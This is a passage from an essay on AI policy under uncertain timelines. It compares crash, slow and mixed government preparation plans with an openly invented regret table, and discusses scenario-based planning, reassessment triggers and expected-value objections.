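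Suppose a government has a fixed budget for preparing for transformative AI. Under a crash plan, it pays only for measures that will be ready within two years. Under a slow plan, it trains specialists and founds research institutes. Under a mixed plan, it splits the money between the two and reviews the split every year. Ord's list of slow projects in *Forethought* includes new research fields and organisations, and he thinks even a book needs about five years to have a real effect. The scores below are invented, and higher numbers mean better preparation.

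| Plan | Early: before 2029 | Middle: 2029 to 2036 | Late: 2037 or after | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | 70 | 45 | 20 | 70 |
| Slow | 5 | 50 | 90 | 65 |
| Mixed | 50 | 60 | 65 | 25 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available in the same future. If AI arrives late, for example, the crash plan scores 20 and the slow plan 90, so the crash plan's regret is 70. The mixed plan is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but its regret is never more than 25. A planner who wants to avoid a very bad mistake would choose it.

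A full analysis would vary the scores as well as the dates, since nobody knows exactly how useful a research institute would be. It would also include a search for better plans. For example, if the mixed plan's main weakness were that it did badly when the technology arrived late, the government might protect the institutes' funding from cuts during the annual reviews.

Sarma and colleagues (2026) give similar advice to American policymakers. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of optimising a plan for one date. They say planners should concentrate on plausible, consequential scenarios for which they are badly prepared, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues favour investments useful in nearly every scenario, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums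 for international coordination.

They also tie the timing of each policy to different evidence. Security measures should begin when AI demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if nobody has deployed it widely. Support for research should continue whatever the expected arrival date. Help for workers can begin when effects on jobs and wages appear, but governments need to set up the programmes and secure funding beforehand.

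They suggest concrete triggers for reassessing the plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind the later scenarios. The second is hard for outsiders to observe because the companies hold most of the data.

Sarma and colleagues warn against turning such indicators into trip wires that set off a fixed response, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and the right response depends on circumstances planners can't foresee. They also note that AI passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of difficult benchmarks, yet no single milestone dramatically changed policy. But that history could equally support a firmer commitment, because if officials tend to explain away each milestone as it passes, a trigger that only requires another assessment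 may change nothing. One compromise would be to fix the reassessment's date and authority in advance but leave its conclusion open.

Preparing for every scenario can also be expensive. Sarma and colleagues note that the danger of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, while the harm from premature rules, such as research that nobody starts, is hard to see. They concede that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready by the earliest credible arrival dates.

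One objection to this approach is that choosing the scenarios brings probabilities back in. In the example, a planner who dismisses late arrival as implausible will choose the crash plan, whose largest regret is then 15, compared with 20 for the mixed plan. A planner who dismisses early arrival will choose the slow plan, with a largest regret of 10 instead of 25. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while any scenario kept in can influence the choice fully, however unlikely it is. Sarma and colleagues' advice to consider "plausible" scenarios doesn't avoid this problem, because deciding what is plausible requires some judgement of probability.

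The objection is correct, but the judgement can be much rougher than a timeline forecast. If middle arrival has a 40% chance, the mixed plan has the highest expected score as long as the chance of early arrival is between about 16% and 51%. The mixed plan also does best under Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, scoring about 11 points more than the slow plan. Ord's forecast gives only about a 10% chance of arrival before 2029, and under it the slow plan does best, though by only about 5 points. The two could therefore both accept the mixed plan without settling their eight-year disagreement about the median. Someone who gave early arrival an 80% chance and middle arrival 15% should prefer the crash plan to the mixed plan by more than 11 points.
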